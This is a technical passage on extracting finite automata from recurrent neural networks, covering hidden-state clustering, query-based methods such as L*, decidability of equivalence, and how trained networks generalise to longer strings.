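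In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained five networks for each Tomita language. Each network had three state units and was trained on Tomita's set of about 20 strings for that language. Two networks for the first language and two for the second correctly classified all 2,047 strings of up to ten bits. None did so for the other five languages, although some fitted the training strings almost perfectly. When trained on a random tenth of the short strings, one network also learned the fourth language.

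Their extraction method adapts the cells to the network. They plot a histogram of each unit's values and cut its range midway between neighbouring peaks. Then they run the network on a set of strings and record the transitions between cells. If the same cell and letter lead to two different cells, they merge them. If a cell contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states, they split it. They start again after each change until no contradictions remain. If no division removes all the contradictions, they conclude that the network may not have a finite-state interpretation. A simplified version, which groups hidden states whose units all agree to within a threshold, gave a correct automaton for every network that had classified all the short strings correctly.

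### Automata that outperform their networks

The networks that learned the ten-state language all misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 bits, usually less than 1%. The automaton extracted from them makes no errors on strings of any length. Ororbia, Xing and colleagues (2017) later found the same for some second-order networks trained on the Tomita languages. Watrous and Kuhn extracted a correct automaton for the first Tomita language even from a network that failed on a string of 100 ones because its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth letter.

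These networks did not implement their automata, because a network doesn't implement an automaton if their outputs differ on even one string. They failed on long strings because of the instability that Omlin and Giles designed their encoding to avoid. The sigmoid version of Minsky's parity network with a gain of 4, which gets 00000 wrong, shows how a correct automaton can be extracted from such a network. If we cut the range of each of its units, E0, E1, O0 and O1, at ½, the procedure finds four cells, each with one unit high and the other three low. The transitions between these cells are the same as in Minsky's original network, so minimisation gives a correct parity automaton.

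The procedure misses the error because it follows only one hidden state per cell. The initial hidden state is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a single 0 takes it to (0.88, 0.12, 0.12, 0.00), which is in the same cell. The procedure therefore records a loop and never computes the hidden state after a second 0. The error keeps growing in the network, and after six zeros the hidden state is (0.75, 0.05, 0.52, 0.02), in a cell that the procedure never reached.

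Before minimisation, the extracted automaton behaves like a modified network that resets its hidden state after every letter to the first one the extraction found in the same cell. The resets remove small errors that would build up in the original network, which is why the automaton can do better. Part of the automaton's reliability therefore comes from the extraction. To show that the network implements the automaton, we would have to check the region condition, which concerns every hidden state in a cell, not just the first.

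Some trained networks do not deteriorate noticeably on longer strings. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that were trained only on short strings and often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. This is a far more demanding test, but it still shows agreement only on a sample of strings.

### Other ways to find the states

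In a 2006 thesis, Jacobsson classifies extraction methods by the kind of machine they produce, how they divide the hidden states, how they find states and transitions, and which networks and tasks they suit. Giles and colleagues search by trying every letter from every cell, which gives a complete table, but some of its transitions may never occur in the network's actual task. Watrous and Kuhn sample transitions from given strings, so their table can have gaps.

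Dividing each neuron's range into equal intervals is impractical for large networks. With 100 neurons, even two intervals each give about 10³⁰ cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that Omlin and Giles had demonstrated the approach in 1996 on networks with only 8 hidden values. A common alternative is *k-means*, which groups a sample of hidden states into a chosen number of clusters. If this number is too small, a cluster may combine hidden states that represent different automaton states.

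Another approach is to make the network form discrete states during training. Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth (1993) computed the hidden state with a step function and used a smooth function only to adjust the weights. Sreerupa Das and Michael Mozer (1994) built a clustering step into the network itself. Kolen comments in *Fool's Gold* that the units of Zeng and colleagues form clusters only in the sense that a digital circuit does. That is a fair description, but it also makes extraction easier. A network of step functions, like a net of McCulloch–Pitts neurons, is a finite automaton by construction, so nobody has to guess where one state ends and the next begins.

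*Splitting and merging by behaviour.* Jacobsson's algorithm, CrySSMEx, starts with a single cell for all hidden states and records how often each output and transition occurs. If a cell and a letter do not determine what comes next, the algorithm splits the cell, using the hidden states that led to different results as examples of what to separate. It merges cells if no recorded continuation distinguishes them, and it stops when every transition is certain. The cells therefore depend on what the hidden states lead to, and nobody has to choose their number in advance.

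In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied the algorithm to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in simple English sentences. The recurrent weights were random, and training had changed only the later layers. On data from 200 sentences, the first round of splitting gave five states and the second gave seven. The five-state machine sometimes predicted the end of a sentence too early, an error the network did not make. Even the final, deterministic machine describes the network's behavior only on the recorded sentences.

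Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, begin with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of the sample strings. They merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the two hidden states point in nearly the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.99). They tested this on networks with 100 hidden units, using 300 ten-letter strings for each extraction. They obtained the right automaton in every run for the first six Tomita languages, and in three runs out of five for the seventh, where average accuracy was 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh.

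Merrill and Tsilivis also compared two versions of a network for the sixth language, one trained for 2 epochs and the other for 20. Both had perfect accuracy on the test strings, but extracting the right automaton from the second took far fewer strings. Further training had apparently moved hidden states with the same role closer together without changing the test accuracy.

Extraction can be a way to build software. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, train recurrent networks specifically so that they can extract *finite-state transducers*, automata that rewrite one string as another, for example "run" as "runs". At each step the network has to predict the output from its hidden state and the next input letter, so the hidden state has to hold the same information as a transducer's state. During training, they penalize the *spectral norm*, the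 largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, to discourage updates that move nearby hidden states apart. They then cluster the hidden states with k-means and split any cluster with conflicting transitions.

The penalty cannot be too strong, because in a tanh network whose recurrent matrix has a spectral norm below 1, the effect of any past input eventually fades away. A flip-flop neuron needs a weight above 1 for the same reason.

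The extracted transducer inflected Cebuano words correctly in 86.5% of unseen examples. A handwritten transducer scored the same but had only 30 states, compared with 280 for the extracted one. A standard learning algorithm without a network scored 13.5%. Pronunciation was harder, with only 20% accuracy for French, because the sound of a letter often depends on later letters. These figures measure the transducers' accuracy on the task rather than their agreement with the networks, which are no longer needed after extraction.

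### Kolen's objection

A cell groups hidden states that are currently close together, but states are equivalent only if they have the same future outputs. Kolen argues that this grouping can produce an illusory finite-state description if nearby hidden states later move apart.

Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units with no external input. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states within a ball of radius 0.01. All of them gave A at first and B after one step. At the seventh step they fell on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole set of hidden states that the network visits in the long run.

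The network is deterministic, but an observer who records only cells will see the same cell lead to different successors at different times. Smaller cells only postpone this. If distances double at every step, making the cells 1,000 times narrower delays the split by about ten steps. Kolen adds that a nondeterministic machine with few states is very hard to tell from a deterministic one with many. The procedure of Giles and colleagues would not show the problem, because it records only one successor for each cell and letter. The automaton it produces is always deterministic, but it can depend on the order in which the search visits the cells.

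Kolen accepts that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants a good automaton and discards the network afterwards. (He also argues that the choice of cells can change how complex a system appears, an objection that applies to far more than neural networks.)

The objection does not apply to every network. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, cite a result by Casey that the procedure of Giles and colleagues succeeds with a fine enough division if the network robustly models a finite automaton. The margin explains why. If a network implements a minimal automaton and every cell has a diameter smaller than the margin, no cell can contain reachable hidden states that stand for different automaton states. Whichever hidden state the procedure follows from a cell, its output is correct and its successor stands for the correct next automaton state. The extracted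 automaton therefore agrees with the network on every string, and minimising it gives the minimal automaton.

The network's tolerance to noise determines how fine the division has to be. If the network still works when noise shifts each coordinate by up to η, hidden states that stand for different automaton states must differ by more than 2η in at least one coordinate, because otherwise noise could move them to the same point. Cells no wider than 2η therefore separate them. (The initial hidden state, which noise has not affected, can have its own cell.) The flip-flop that tolerates η = 0.25 needs at most four intervals. Hidden states may still move apart, as long as they stay within the region for one automaton state, because minimisation merges the cells in that region.

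The guarantee applies only if the network is robust, which is usually what an observer of a trained network wants to find out. Without knowing this, nobody can tell whether a given division is fine enough. Obtaining the same automaton from several divisions, as Giles and colleagues did, is good evidence but not a proof.

### Networks whose language is not regular

Blair and Pollack devised a test for whether a finite automaton can describe a trained network at all. They begin by dividing the hidden states into two cells, those where the network accepts and those where it rejects. In each round they split the cells so that two hidden states stay together only if each letter takes both to the same cell. After each round they draw an automaton with an arrow from one cell to another wherever some hidden state in the first moves to the second.

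At first, the same letter may lead from one cell to several others. If the splitting reaches a point where each letter leads from each cell to only one cell, the automaton is deterministic and the cells meet the region condition. The automaton then describes the network exactly, and further rounds of splitting change nothing. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

A computer cannot split a continuous set exactly, so Blair and Pollack replaced it with a grid of points. Splitting always ends on a finite grid, even if the language is not regular, so they compared the results from two grids, one finer than the other. As the grid becomes finer, the size of the automaton should level off if the language is regular and keep growing if it is not. They trained networks with two hidden units and 17 parameters on the Tomita training sets.

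| Tomita language | Epochs of training | States on a 200 × 200 grid | States on a 500 × 500 grid | Minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All these networks classified their training strings correctly, but the ones for languages 2, 3 and 7 appeared to be nonregular and still did after 10,000 epochs. Blair and Pollack suggest that a nonregular language may be the simpler way for a small network to fit so few strings. They regard the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

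The network for the fourth language became regular between epochs 371 and 372. Its weights moved a total distance of 0.004, and the largest automaton on the finer grid shrank from 2,564 states to 4. A tiny change in the weights can therefore determine whether a network has an exact finite-state description, even when its answers on the training strings stay the same.

The hidden states of the network for the fifth Tomita language form no obvious clusters, but the method still finds an automaton with seven states. This automaton is already minimal, because the method separates hidden states only when their future outputs differ. The minimal automaton for the fifth language has four states, so at least at this resolution, the network recognises a different regular language that also fits the training strings.

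The early rounds can be informative even for a network that never becomes regular. For the network trained on the second language, the automaton after two rounds shows that the network rejects every string that ends in 1. After three rounds, the automaton also shows that the network accepts 10, 1010 and all longer repetitions of 10, and rejects every string that ends in 110.

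## Extracting an automaton by querying the network

An automaton extracted by dividing up the hidden states can correctly classify strings that its network misclassifies. The methods in this section instead build the automaton from the network's outputs on chosen strings, and they use hidden states, if at all, only to decide which strings to try.

### The L* algorithm

Most of these methods adapt L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown regular language through two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether a given string is in the language. An *equivalence query* tests whether a complete proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

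L* records the answers in a table with a prefix for each row and a suffix for each column. Each entry says whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Some rows stand for states of the automaton, and the others extend those prefixes by one letter to show where the transitions lead. Before L* proposes an automaton, the table has to meet two conditions:

- *Closed.* Every extension has the same row as some state. If one does not, it becomes a new state, and L* adds its extensions.
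- *Consistent.* If two states have the same row, they still have the same row after adding the same letter to both. If they do not, L* adds a suffix that tells them apart.

For PARITY, the language of strings with an odd number of ones, L* starts with the empty string as its only state and only suffix. The empty string and 0 are not in the language, but 1 is. No state has the same row as 1, so 1 becomes a second state, and L* adds rows for 10 and 11.

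| Prefix | Role | In PARITY? |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | state | no |
| 1 | state | yes |
| 0 | extension of the empty string | no |
| 10 | extension of 1 | yes |
| 11 | extension of 1 | no |

The letter 0 maps each state to itself, because 0 has the same row as the empty string and 10 has the same row as 1. The letter 1 swaps the states. This is the parity automaton, found with five membership queries, and the first equivalence query confirms it.

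The first guess can be wrong. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability* (Mayr, 2019) gives an example with the language (ab)*. At first the strings a and b have the same row, since neither is in the language, so in the guessed automaton both lead to the same state, and it accepts bb as well as ab. Given bb as a counterexample, L* makes b and bb states too. The table is then inconsistent, because a and b have the same row but ab is in the language and bb is not. Adding the suffix b separates them and gives the correct automaton with three states.

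L* needs at most n guesses if the minimal automaton has n states. If two prefixes have different rows, appending some continuation to both gives one string that is in the language and one that is not, so the prefixes lead to different states of the minimal automaton. The table can therefore never have more than n different rows, and every counterexample adds at least one.

### What it costs to compare a network with an automaton

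We can answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but we cannot answer an equivalence query this way because it concerns infinitely many strings.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that a network using a fixed number of bits is a finite machine, so comparing it with an extracted automaton is possible in principle. (The paper also proves that, for programs acting in an environment of unbounded size, no algorithm can compute how many tests are enough to show that two of them always behave alike.) According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), comparing two deterministic automata takes time polynomial in the number of states, but even a small network can have far too many states for this to be practical.

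With exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every network whether it matches a given automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove this in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* for language models with the activation function max(0, x). Their alphabet has one letter, a, and their automaton has one state, where it either produces another a or stops, each with probability ½. The network simulates a Turing machine. One of its units stays at 0 until the machine halts, which keeps the network's probabilities for "a" and "stop" at ½ each. When the machine halts, the probability of "a" rises to ⅔. The network therefore matches the automaton if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

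Deciding whether a network matches an automaton is no easier for acceptors. An exact network can simulate a Turing machine, running one step for each input letter and accepting once the machine has halted. This network matches the automaton that rejects every string if and only if the machine never halts.

Marzouk and de la Higuera list as open the related problem of deciding whether the strings to which a language model gives at least a certain weight are exactly those that a given automaton accepts. For networks with the activation function max(0, x), one of their own corollaries implies that no algorithm can decide this. By that corollary, no algorithm can decide whether the network gives any string at least that weight, which is the same problem when the automaton rejects every string.

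Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but not necessarily quick to solve. Checking all strings up to length m is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Running time here is measured relative to the number of digits in m, not m itself.

A weaker question is whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever give a string probabilities that differ by more than c. This is decidable if both machines are *consistent*, which means that each one's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. We can compare the two probabilities string by string until each machine has less than c of its total probability left. The probabilities of any later string must then differ by less than c. However, Yining Chen and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary network of this kind is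 consistent.

If the strings have a maximum length, this question is NP-hard even for networks with very low precision. The hardness in the proof comes from the automaton, whose nondeterministic transitions encode a logic puzzle, while the network's hidden state never changes. The proof therefore does not show that comparing a low-precision network with a deterministic automaton is hard.

### Using hidden states to look for counterexamples

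*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) replaces the equivalence query with a comparison of two automata. One is the guess from L*, and the other is built from a coarse division of the hidden states into cells, by the usual procedure of following one hidden state from each cell. At first, all hidden states are in a single cell.

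They explore both automata in parallel. The guess is minimal, so if the two automata are equivalent, each cell must correspond to exactly one state of the guess. There are two ways in which this can fail:

- *The network and the guess classify a string differently.* The string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the guess.
- *Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the guess.* Some suffix then makes the guess classify the two strings differently, because it is minimal. Weiss and colleagues add this suffix to both strings and run the network on the results. If the guess is wrong about either, they have a counterexample. If it is right about both, the cell contains hidden states with different futures, and they split it.

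In the two-neuron loop that counts ones modulo four, with hidden states (p, q), dividing the hidden states too coarsely gave an automaton with a single state. The comparison with the parity automaton reveals this kind of mistake. Suppose each split divides the hidden states at 0 along the coordinate in which the conflicting states differ.

| Strings in conflict | Their hidden states | Split |
|---|---|---|
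| empty string and 1 | (−1, −1) and (−1.000, 0.995) | q at 0 |
| 1 and 11 | (−1.000, 0.995) and (0.995, 1.000) | p at 0, where q is positive |
| empty string and 111 | (−1, −1) and (1.000, −0.995) | p at 0, where q is negative |

The guess is right about the strings in all three conflicts, so each conflict leads to a split. The four resulting cells fit the parity automaton, and the search ends.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified the string. The search can still end too early. For example, it could accept the parity automaton for the sigmoid version of Minsky's network with a gain of 4. That network's four cells fit the automaton, but the network gets 00000 wrong. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network.

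Early on, both automata reflect only very short strings, so they can easily match while both are too simple. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and they make the first split much finer than the others by cutting up to ten coordinates at once. Each later split adds one cell. If the search does not finish within a time limit, they return the latest guess.

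In an extended version with the same title, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) tested the search without such precautions. It then accepted most first guesses without finding a counterexample, and the automata became much less accurate.

### Strings that well-trained networks get wrong

The method found the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each, from networks with two layers of 100 units. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states, and the method extracted the exact target automaton from 36 of them. For the ten-state automata, they tried dividing each unit's range into two intervals, but that extraction did not finish in 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

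The more revealing experiments used networks that appeared perfect. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

Another network was trained to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with any letters in between. It also had perfect training and test accuracy. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. About 85 seconds later, the search rejected this automaton because the network wrongly accepts aca11, which has no digit above 1. When time ran out, L*'s latest automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on all training strings and at least 99.9% of random strings.

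A method that searches for the simplest good automaton might have stopped at the correct one and missed the network's errors. That helps with learning the language, but not with finding out what the network does.

Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, so no finite automaton can be correct at every depth of nesting. Each guess handled nesting to a certain depth, and each new counterexample usually increased that depth by one. In 400 seconds, the search reached depth 8 on both networks tested, while random sampling reached 2 on one and 3 on the other, because random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses that balance. The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepts, although this network had classified about 44,700 training strings correctly.

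### Sampling strings for a probabilistic guarantee

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, answer equivalence queries without using hidden states. They draw random strings and check whether the network and the guessed automaton agree on all of them. This works for any classifier of strings and gives a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee.

The guarantee has two parameters, which we choose in advance: a permitted error rate ε and a permitted risk δ. For the i-th guess, the method draws

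rᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

strings, rounded up. Suppose the guess is wrong about more than a fraction ε of strings. The probability that rᵢ independent strings all miss the errors is then less than (1 − ε)^rᵢ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ. Adding this up over all guesses gives a total risk below δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first guess needs 74 strings and the tenth needs 199. Lowering ε to one in a million raises the first number to about 3.7 million.

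If a guess passes, we can be 95% confident (for δ = 0.05) that it disagrees with the network on less than a fraction ε of strings from the distribution we sampled. The guarantee does not cover other distributions or strings longer than those we sampled. For the unit that stops counting at ten ones, the parity automaton passes for every ε and δ if we sample only strings of up to ten bits.

The search through hidden states would find the error in this unit. If the cells are intervals and each split falls between the conflicting hidden states, every additional 1 causes another split until the count reaches 10, and the eleventh 1 gives a counterexample. However, Weiss and colleagues found that sampling alone was enough to extract all seven Tomita languages.

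L* may never finish if the network's language is not regular, so Mayr and Yovine limit the number of states or the length of the queries. If the method reaches a limit, the last guess has failed its test, but the number of disagreements still gives a weaker guarantee. Mayr's formula gives an error rate of at most about 9% for three disagreements among 199 strings with δ = 0.05.

The same network can yield many different automata. Mayr ran the method 20 times on a poorly trained network and obtained 11 automata, with between 4 and 27 states. A low error rate can also hide an important mistake. A network trained on sequences of actions in an online shop made one error in 16,000 test strings, when it accepted a sequence in which a customer empties the shopping cart and then buys its contents. Most of the extracted automata rejected this sequence, so anyone who read only one of those automata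 would have thought the network had learned the rule.

### Vector inputs, probabilities and nested strings

L* needs a finite alphabet, but many networks take vectors of real numbers as input. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata whose transitions are labeled with intervals, or boxes in higher dimensions, instead of letters. Their method is *passive*, meaning it uses recorded runs of the network instead of queries.

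The user first supplies a rough input grounding by dividing the possible inputs into finitely many classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method then builds a tree of the recorded runs, in which two runs share a branch as long as their inputs belong to the same classes. If four runs begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they share a first transition labelled [1.4, 3.39]. If two runs go through the same classes but the network gives different outputs, the classes are too coarse, and the user has to try finer ones. Finally, the method merges states whose hidden states point in similar directions, much as Merrill and Tsilivis do.

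The data therefore determine the intervals and can show that the classes are wrong, but they do not produce the classes. The automaton also covers only the intervals learned from recorded runs. In the example, if no recorded run begins with a number above 3.39, the automaton has no first transition for a run that begins with 8.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on versions of the Tomita languages in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one letter and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The two ranges meet at 0, so no continuous grounding maps their union onto two letters. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test strings for all seven languages, but a random sample contains few inputs very close to 0, which would be the hardest for a continuous network.

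*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss et al., 2019) adapts L* to language models by comparing the probabilities of the next letter and treating probabilities that differ only slightly as equal. The resulting probabilistic automata predicted the next word at least as well as two other kinds of approximation of the same networks, measured by word error rate and a ranking score.

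da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extend the sampling approach to nested languages such as balanced parentheses. They use *tree automata*, which read trees instead of strings, and their method also works for transformers. An earlier method had queried networks only about strings with matching parentheses. For a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, this restriction led to exactly the right grammar. But when da Silva and Yovine also tried unbalanced strings, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 queries.

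### From outputs to hidden states

One counterexample shows that a network does not implement a given automaton. The network that accepts aca11 does not implement the automaton for its target language, even if its hidden states form clusters that look exactly like that automaton's states.

L* also gives a lower limit on the number of states, and this limit is certain. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, so any automaton with the same outputs as the network needs at least as many states as the guess. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple lists in JSON, a common data format. Six states are enough for this language, and the network had perfect test accuracy. But the last guess before time ran out had 441 states, so no automaton with fewer states can match the network's outputs.

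Showing that a network does implement an automaton is harder. If the two gave the same output on every string, a state map would have to exist, provided that the network's update and output letter are continuous and the automaton is minimal. A PAC guarantee is not enough, because ε is never zero and a single disagreement rules out a state map with the right outputs. When the search by Weiss and colleagues succeeds, the cells it ends with are natural candidates for the regions in Forcada's condition, but someone would still have to prove that they meet it.

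## Fitting examples and implementing the automaton

Extraction methods start with a trained network. Whether that network contains an automaton to extract depends on training, which only adjusts the weights to fit a finite set of strings. Very different networks can fit the same strings.

### Two networks that agree up to length ten

Two units are meant to compute parity. The first is the second-order unit hₜ = tanh(2vₜhₜ₋₁), which starts at 1 and has vₜ = 1 for the letter 0 and vₜ = −1 for the letter 1. The second is a counter that starts at 0 and adds slightly too much for each 1. Its update is hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + 1.04uₜ, and its output is cos(πhₜ). In both units, a positive output means "even" and a negative one means "odd".

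After k ones the counter is at 1.04k, which is 0.04k above the correct count. Its answer is right as long as this error is below ½, which holds for up to twelve ones. Both units therefore classify all 2,047 strings of up to ten bits correctly.

Longer strings can separate the two units, but only at some lengths. The counter is wrong for 13 to 37 ones, right again for 38 to 62, wrong for 63 to 87, and so on.

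| Length of random strings | Counter's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 150 | 4% |
| 200 | 92% |

Someone who tested the counter only at length 100 would probably conclude that it had learned parity, apart from a few slips.

We can also change the hidden state slightly and let the network continue. If we lower the first unit's state from 0.957 by 0.12 and then feed in zeros, the error shrinks to 0.025, then 0.004, then less than 0.001. In the counter, the error never shrinks. Raising its initial state by 0.12 makes it misclassify a string of ten ones, which it classified correctly before. This test measures error correction, which implementation in exact arithmetic doesn't require. For example, the unit hₜ = (1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁ implements parity, although its errors never shrink either.

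The third test is to start from another hidden state that should stand for the same automaton state. After eight ones the counter is at 8.32, which should stand for "even" just as 0 does. From there, the string 11111 takes the counter to 13.52, and the output is "even" when it should be "odd". The fault appears after five letters, compared with thirteen from the usual start. The tanh unit passes this test from any starting value between 0.707 and 1, because that interval is its region for "even" and the unit meets the region condition.

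### How far trained networks stay correct

Longer strings are the easiest of the three tests to run. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages. Many earlier experiments trained networks to predict letters or translate strings, although the theorems they were meant to test concern acceptance. Butoi and colleagues produced half of their candidate negative examples by making a few random edits to strings in the language, because completely random strings are often too easy to reject. Majority was the only non-regular language for which any architecture classified longer strings perfectly. The transformer succeeded on fewer languages than the two recurrent networks.

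More recent results cover tasks close to the two running examples. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Some of their tasks require the network to remember only the first letter. If the alphabet has two letters, this is a one-bit memory that is written once and then only read. The table gives average accuracies over three runs.

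| Task | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 100% | 100% | 53.4% |
| first letter, out of two | 82.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| first letter, out of four | 61.4% | 100% | 30.1% |
| position on a ring | 100% | 60.3% | 25.8% |

The plain network learned parity perfectly but often failed to remember a single letter. Pert and colleagues point out that early letters pass through more updates than later ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because parity depends on the first letter too.

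The same group had earlier studied infinite words in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2025). A *Büchi automaton* reads an infinite word and accepts it if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. A network can't read an infinite word, but if the word consists of a beginning u followed by endless repetitions of v, the finite string u$v describes it completely. The strings that describe accepted words form an ordinary regular language. The networks learned 27 such languages, whose automata had 3 to 105 states. The languages came from specifications for lifts, traffic lights and arbiters.

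The 27 networks were trained on strings of up to 64 letters and tested on strings of up to 512. On lengths beyond the training range, 23 networks scored above 99.9% and two more scored at least 98%. The remaining two were also perfect at the training lengths and well beyond them, but their accuracy then fell to 50%, starting at length 345 for one and 300 for the other. A test that stopped at 256 would have missed both failures, and we don't know how many of the other 25 networks would fail at 5,000. Both failures involved an automaton with an accepting state that it can never leave, so the network had to remember one event through everything that followed. Pert and colleagues suspect this caused the failures but have not confirmed it.

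### Hidden states that merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed a network while it learned parity. The network had 100 recurrent units with the activation function max(0, x) and trained on every string of up to ten bits. After training, its error was close to zero even on strings of 10,000 bits.

They extracted an automaton after every epoch. They treated each training string's hidden state as a state of the automaton, and two hidden states as the same state if they were closer than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation. At first, the small random weights kept the hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began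 to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings then dropped suddenly, at all lengths at once.

In total, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and in every pair both states had the same correct future outputs. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the hidden states as a whole did not shrink together. The final automaton still had many more than two states, but minimising it gave the parity automaton. The network has several states for "even" and several for "odd", like the rotating point that counts modulo four.

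The theory that van Rossem and Saxe propose considers two strings whose hidden states are already close. Let D be the squared distance between these hidden states, and suppose the training set contains N continuations of both strings. Let S be the average squared slope of the outputs between the two states, so that SD is the average squared difference between their outputs. The theory treats the hidden states and the output functions as free to move in whatever direction reduces the error fastest, and it approximates the output functions by straight lines. It follows from the resulting equations that

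S − rD/N

stays constant during training, where r is the speed at which the output functions learn relative to the hidden states.

If both strings need the same outputs after every continuation, training reduces S and D together until one of them reaches zero. Suppose r/N = 1, and D starts at 0.04 and S at 0.25. Then D reaches zero when S is 0.21, and the states merge. If we swap the starting values, S reaches zero first and the states stay apart, with D = 0.21. If the strings need different outputs after some continuation, D can't reach zero, because one hidden state can't produce both outputs.

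Two agreeing states therefore merge if S is greater than rD/N at the start. Small initial weights help, because each letter then brings hidden states closer together, so D starts tiny for long strings. More training data also helps, because it increases N. The experiments fit these predictions. Pairs merged only if both strings were long enough, although some long pairs never merged. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of data, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 bits rose from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary.

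The simple version of the theory does not explain why the tree forms first. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the hidden states reached after longer strings move faster, because the same weights act on them more often. In a second version of the theory, two states that move at different speeds can move apart before they merge.

They state that a finite learned automaton must be correct at every length if the training set contains all strings up to the size of the *task's* automaton, which is too strong. For parity, that would require only strings of up to two letters. The capped unit has finitely many states and fits far longer strings than that, but it still fails on eleven ones. The guarantee has to take the size of the learned automaton into account, as the earlier bound of m + n − 2 does. The better evidence that their network is correct at every length is that the extracted automaton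 minimises to the parity automaton, together with the tests at length 10,000. It remains uncertain whether differences below the 1% threshold could ever grow.

They found similar behaviour with tanh units and with random automata of up to seven states. In a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not.

### Reading automaton states from hidden states

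We can also start from the correct automaton, rather than extract one, and test whether the network's hidden state reveals the automaton's state. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues did this in *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) for about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They ran each trained network and the minimal automaton for its language on the same strings, then trained a *decoder*, a classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the hidden state.

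They measured *decoding accuracy*, which is how often the decoder outputs the automaton's current state, and *transitional accuracy*, which is how often the decoder satisfies the transition equation for a state map on the sample strings.

Decoding accuracy was not very high, and it fell as the automata got larger. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues then merged automaton states into "superstates", at each step choosing the pair whose merger improved decoding most. This reached 90% accuracy with fewer mergers than random merging. For a language of simple email addresses, the procedure first merged two states that both read runs of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. For a language of dates, it tended to merge states that represent the same position in the string.

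These mergers differ from those in the parity network, where the merged hidden states had the same future. No two states of a minimal automaton have the same future, so every superstate loses a distinction that matters for some string. The machine made of superstates can be nondeterministic, and it may accept strings outside the language. Merging by itself also makes decoding easier. The parity automaton has only one possible merger, which leaves a single state, so the decoder is always right.

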